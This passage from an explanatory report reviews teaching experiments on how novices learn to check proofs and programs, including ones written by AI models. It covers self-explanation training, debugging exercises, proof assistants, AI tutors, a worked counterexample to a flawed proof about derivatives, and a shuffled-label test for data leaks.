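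Understanding a result also requires following every function it depends on. Suppose a student has a 32.5% chance of correctly tracing any one short function, the success rate in Zi and colleagues' experiment, and a result depends on three of them. If the attempts were independent, the student would trace all three correctly about 3% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a student who traces one function correctly is more likely to trace the others, but it could not exceed 32.5%. Even a student who traced every function correctly could still miss an error in the order of the steps, such as the leak.

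No novice in these experiments worked on a large project. Zi and colleagues used functions of a few lines, and participants in the studies by Prather and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin had 35 minutes. Pădurean and colleagues gave students a week, but for small separate exercises. The pull requests came from real projects, but Asdaque and colleagues counted what reviewers wrote, so their count leaves out errors that the reviewers also missed. We therefore don't know how often novices miss errors in a program of several thousand lines, though there is little reason to expect them to do better than they did on a function that fits on one screen.

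## Teaching experiments: how novices learn to verify

Teachers can train novices to read more carefully, give them faulty work to diagnose, or have them write proofs that a program checks. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with short exercises rather than the large projects that agents now write.

### Explaining each line of a proof

Self-explanation training teaches students to stop after each line of a proof and work out why it follows from earlier lines or from something they already know. Loughborough University offers a booklet that teaches this in about 20 minutes. The booklet also teaches students to tell a real explanation from a paraphrase or a remark such as "OK, this makes sense".

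A copy of the booklet at the University of Texas at El Paso includes a practice proof that there is no smallest positive number. The proof supposes that a smallest one, *r*, exists, so that 0 < *r* < *s* for every positive number *s*. Half of *r* is positive and smaller than *r*, which is a contradiction. A student who tries to explain the line about *s* may notice that *s* could be *r* itself, and *r* is not smaller than *r*. The line should say *r* ≤ *s*. The rest of the proof still works with this correction, but a student who reads only for the general idea will miss the error.

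Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, tested self-explanation training on mathematics undergraduates in three experiments. In the first, they randomly assigned 76 students to receive either the training or a text on the history of right-angled triangles. All the students then read the same proof about prime numbers, commented on it line by line, and took a comprehension test. The trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. They also gave more real explanations, an average of 11.5 compared with 5.8.

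The second experiment recorded the eye movements of 28 students. After the training, students shifted their gaze between the lines of a proof more often than the control group did. Mathematicians also read this way.

The third experiment took place in ordinary lectures with 107 first-year students. About half spent 15 minutes on the training booklet, while the rest read about time management. The trained students scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a test that day and 0.35 higher on a test of a different proof 20 days later. An advantage of 0.35 would move an average student to about the 64th percentile.

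But these tests measured how well students understood a proof, and none asked them to find an error. Hodds and colleagues suggest that students often miss errors because they don't read thoroughly enough. If so, the training should help with faulty proofs too, but that still needs testing.

They also describe an earlier study of e-Proofs, which are proofs with highlighting and a recorded commentary on each part. Students who used them remembered less than students who spent the same time with the plain text, perhaps because they had less need to explain the proof themselves. A student who asks a model to explain every line of its proof may have the same problem.

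### Exercises with faulty programs

*How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces HypoCompass, a system in which a language model plays students who have written faulty programs and a real student plays their teaching assistant. The real student first writes tests that might expose mistakes, then chooses among several explanations of what is wrong. The simulated student corrects the program if the explanation is right; otherwise it says it is confused and points to behaviour the explanation doesn't fit.

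Nineteen students took a debugging test before and after using HypoCompass, in a session of about an hour. Their scores rose by 11.7%, and they finished 13.6% faster. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from having just taken a similar test. It also had no later test to show whether the gains lasted.

*BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2024) trains a narrower skill, finding an input that makes a faulty program give a wrong answer. The student has to supply the input, the wrong output and the right output. For example, one program should add up the positive numbers in a list but adds up the negative ones. Given 1, −2 and 3, it returns −2 instead of 4. In the study, 741 students in an introductory C course tried such exercises, and the success rates on three problems were 67.2%, 40.5% and 39.2%. Students did about as well on faults generated by a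 model as on faults written by a teacher, so a teacher can produce plenty of practice material with little effort. The study did not measure whether the practice made students better at debugging.

One of the harder problems shows why choosing a test takes skill. A program should print the average of a list of rainfall measurements, or "no rain" if there are no valid ones. The faulty version doesn't check for an empty list, so it tries to divide by zero when given one. A test with rainfall of 1, 2 and 3 misses this, because the program correctly prints 2.00. Numbers that are easy to average by hand can also hide a second fault in the printed code. It divides one whole number by another, which in C discards the fraction, so the same test still passes, but rainfall of 1 and 2 gives an average of 1.00 instead of 1.50.

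Students in both studies knew that the programs they received were faulty. Adding some correct programs would let them practice detecting faults as well as diagnosing them.

Professional programmers also depend on a good guess about the cause. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020) reports experiments in which developers who received a list of possible causes were six times as likely to succeed. This shows that a good hypothesis helps with the fault at hand, but it doesn't show that people learn to come up with hypotheses themselves.

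### Proofs that a program checks

A student who uses a proof assistant learns immediately when a proof has a gap. Teachers hope this will make students stricter with their proofs on paper. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux, 2025) found many reports of courses that use proof assistants, but few studies of their effect on paper proofs.

*Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara, 2025) describes five volunteers at the University of Zurich who were taught Lean in eleven extra sessions. In the final exam, the volunteers averaged 46 points out of 60, and about 35 other students averaged 34.9. The researchers argue that the groups started out equal because their averages on the first exercise sheet were 18.7 and 18.2 out of 20. But at least half of each group scored 19 or more, so the sheet was too easy to pick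 out the strongest students. The volunteers may have been better or keener from the start, and the extra sessions also gave them more teaching.

Other encouraging results also come from students who chose to take part. Thoma and Iannone (2021), in *Learning about Proof with the Theorem Prover LEAN*, compared 36 student proofs after voluntary Lean workshops. According to Tran Minh and colleagues, Thoma and Iannone found a plausible link between using Lean and writing better-structured proofs. Otte (2026), in *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course*, studied software in which students write proofs in a restricted set of sentences that resemble ordinary language. Its users wrote more explicit proofs on paper, even when they used the software in English and wrote the proof in Dutch. Otte cautions that these students had also chosen to use the software.

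Courses with less readable software have done worse. *ProofBuddy* (2023) cites a course that taught students to prove theorems in the proof assistant Coq but did not significantly improve their paper proofs. Another course made students add comments to their Coq proofs, with only minimal improvement. Patrick Massot taught first-year students in Orsay with ordinary Lean for two years and found the transfer to paper "disappointing", so he switched to a version closer to natural language.

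Software can also encourage bad habits. *Waterproof Editor* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Waterproof users introduced variables and stated their goals more often than other students, but they also forgot more often to check conditions on the values they chose. In a proof that requires a positive number δ, for instance, a student might choose a formula for δ and never check that it is positive. The developers traced the problem to one feature of the software and have since improved it.

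Besides possibly improving paper proofs, some teaching software gives students practice in matching formal statements to informal ones. Tran Minh and colleagues describe Edukera, which asks students to translate sentences such as "Someone read all books by Victor Hugo" into logical notation. A student who puts "someone" and "all books" in the wrong order gets "for every book by Hugo, someone has read it", which could be true even if no single person had read them all. The studies of paper proofs don't show whether this practice helps people catch a mistranslated theorem.

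### AI tutors

Recent trials of AI tutors are larger, but they measure how well students learn a subject, which is only part of learning to check work in it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils helped by the AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The companies tested their own product and call the trial exploratory.

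*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor with ordinary revision for school science exams. The AI group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but 31% of the 929 pupils never took the final test, and more of these were in the control group. If the two groups lost different kinds of pupils, the estimate could be too high or too low.

Tracing a program means working out what it does as it runs. This is closer to verification, and many beginners do it badly. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested whether traces written by AI help. They improved immediate performance at TU Delft, mainly on one type of loop, but made no overall difference at the University of Toronto.

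Students may also need to learn how to ask for help. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) randomly assigned students in a programming course to four kinds of brief instruction, from a simple reminder to an exercise in writing prompts with automated feedback. It reports that the instruction improved prompts meant for learning. About six weeks later, the students took a paper test without AI. The delay was longer than in the self-explanation experiment, but the instruction was about writing prompts, so the test wouldn't show whether students had learned to find errors.

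### Finding a gap in a proof

Suppose a model claims that if a function *f* has a derivative everywhere near 0, and the derivative at 0 is positive, then *f* is increasing on some interval around 0. It gives this proof:

1. Since *f*′(0) is positive, *f*′ is positive on some small interval around 0.
2. Take any *a* < *b* in that interval. By the mean value theorem, *f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*) = *f*′(*c*)(*b* − *a*) for some *c* between them. The right-hand side is positive, so *f*(*b*) is greater than *f*(*a*).

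The claim holds for familiar functions such as *x* or sin *x*, so trying a few of those won't expose a problem. The University of Oxford's *Studying independently* suggests asking where a proof uses each assumption. The second step uses the assumption that *f* has a derivative near 0, which the mean value theorem requires. The first step uses the assumption that *f*′(0) is positive, but it draws a conclusion about a whole interval from that fact about a single point. The step would be valid if *f*′ were continuous at 0, but the model's proof doesn't include that assumption.

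To find out whether the gap matters, consider this function:

*f*(*x*) = *x* + 2*x*² sin(1/*x*) for *x* ≠ 0, and *f*(0) = 0

Its derivative at 0 is the limit of *f*(*h*)/*h* = 1 + 2*h* sin(1/*h*) as *h* approaches 0. The sine stays between −1 and 1, so the second term vanishes and *f*′(0) = 1. Everywhere else, the usual rules give

*f*′(*x*) = 1 + 4*x* sin(1/*x*) − 2 cos(1/*x*)

Close to 0 the middle term is tiny, but the last term keeps oscillating between −2 and 2. At *x* = 1/(2π*n*), for any positive whole number *n*, the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so *f*′(*x*) = −1. At *x* = 1/((2*n* + 1)π), the cosine is −1 and *f*′(*x*) = 3. Both kinds of point occur arbitrarily close to 0, so *f* decreases somewhere in every interval around 0. For example, *f*(0.15) is about 0.167, but *f*(0.17) is about 0.147.

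The claim is therefore false. An author could repair it by adding the assumption that *f*′ is continuous at 0, or keep the original assumptions and claim only that *f*(*x*) is greater than *f*(0) just to the right of 0 and smaller just to the left. This weaker claim holds for the function above because *f*(*x*)/*x* = 1 + 2*x* sin(1/*x*) is positive whenever 0 < |*x*| < 1/2.

Few beginners could invent this function, but they can find the gap by asking about the assumptions. They can then ask a model or a teacher for a counterexample and check it with the calculation above.

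### Shuffling the labels

A beginner can test for a data leak, such as the one in the textbook example, without finding the faulty step:

1. Put the labels in random order and leave the measurements as they are.
2. Delete every file that an earlier run saved.
3. Rerun the whole analysis from the raw data, including the choice of predictors.
4. Repeat this with several random orders.

Shuffled labels have no real connection to the measurements, so a sound analysis should do no better than guessing. With 50 samples split evenly between two classes, a single run could easily give an error of 40% or 60% by chance. An error near 3% in run after run means the analysis has a leak.

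A student can easily forget to delete the saved files. Suppose the first script has saved its 100 chosen predictors, and the student shuffles the labels but reruns only the later scripts. The saved predictors were chosen to match the original labels and have no special connection to the shuffled ones, so the error goes back to about 50%. The student then concludes that there is no leak, although the leak is in the first script, which did not run again.

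The student also has to know what error rate guessing would produce. If 90% of the patients are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy is wrong only 10% of the time, with or without a leak.

Some faults pass the check even when the student runs it correctly. Suppose one measurement is whether the patient takes a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing the disease. It predicts the disease almost perfectly but is useless for early detection. Shuffling the labels breaks the connection between the drug and the disease, so the analysis does no better than chance and looks sound. Someone has to know when each measurement was taken to catch this problem. The check also can't reveal whether a real trend has the wrong sign.

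### Checking as a project grows

Both checks are manageable for one claim or one script. In a larger project, a novice also has to decide when to check each part and what to recheck after a change. A simple list helps with both. For the coastal weather study, it might look like this:

| Part | Relies on | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance helper | Nothing | Coast at 10, station at 30: the answer is 20 |
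| Average squared distance | Helper | Stations 10 and 20 km inland: the answer is 250 |
| Temperature trend | Helper | Invented data that warm by 0.1 degrees per km inland: the answer is +0.1 |
| Logarithm of distance | Helper | Station 1 km inland: the answer is 0 |

If the student checks the helper before asking the agent for the analyses, the first row shows the wrong sign before anything else depends on it. Checking the average first would be falsely reassuring, because it is 250 with either sign.

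If someone finds the fault later, the list also shows the student which three analyses to rerun after correcting the helper. The logarithm check immediately reveals the leftover minus sign. A computer can rerun every check automatically after each change.

Proofs need the same kind of list. If an author repairs the claim about derivatives by requiring *f*′ to be continuous, every theorem that cites it must now meet that condition. A theorem that only needs *f*(*x*) to be greater than *f*(0) just to the right of 0 can cite the weaker version instead.

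A second person can derive the most important result without first reading the model's version. In the coastal study, a colleague might calculate the trend in a spreadsheet using raw temperatures from a few stations.

Of these habits, self-explanation has the best experimental support, at least for understanding proofs. Asking where a proof uses each assumption is a similar exercise, but Hodds and colleagues did not test it separately. Only the small HypoCompass study supports practice with faulty programs. A statistical argument shows that the shuffled-label check can expose a leak, but not that novices will remember to rerun everything.

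The case for checking parts early, listing dependencies, rerunning tests and getting a second derivation rests mainly on professional practice. There is some indirect evidence for rerunning tests, since the agents that rarely reran them had the worst results in SWE-Milestone. None of the teaching experiments compared novices who kept these habits through a long project with novices who didn't.

### Whether novices must first learn to write the work themselves

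Some evidence suggests that people who haven't produced work unaided will be worse at checking it. In the experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who learned a new library without AI ran into more errors than those who used it, and later did better on debugging questions. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 26 students who programmed without AI with 29 who used it. On a quiz about their work immediately afterward, the unaided students scored 53% and the others 41%, and the gap was the same 48 hours later. Just after the session, 85% of the unaided students could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used AI.

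It is hard to spot a mistake in a program one barely remembers, but recalling a line is different from finding a fault in it. The unaided students also spent more time on the work, averaging 11.4 minutes on the third task compared with 5.9 for the AI group. The extra time alone could explain some of the difference in memory.

By contrast, Ma and colleagues argue that students who learn to debug from their own mistakes have to write, understand and diagnose code all at once, which can be frustrating. HypoCompass has the model write the code so that students can concentrate on diagnosis, and the students' scores improved. Self-explanation training also improved how students read proofs, without having them write any. Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing one, as with the counterexample about derivatives.

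However, none of these students were complete beginners. The HypoCompass participants had to attempt a programming exercise before joining, and the students in the self-explanation experiments were already studying mathematics at university. The results show that people with some training can get better at checking without more practice at writing, but not that a complete beginner could skip writing altogether. Ma and colleagues leave open how much programming skill a student needs.

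The case against having a model do everything is therefore stronger than the case for making novices do everything unaided first. A reasonable compromise is for novices to write a very small version of the program by hand before asking an agent for the full one. A student who has calculated the distances and the temperature trend for three stations has practised the method and has a known answer to test the agent's program against.
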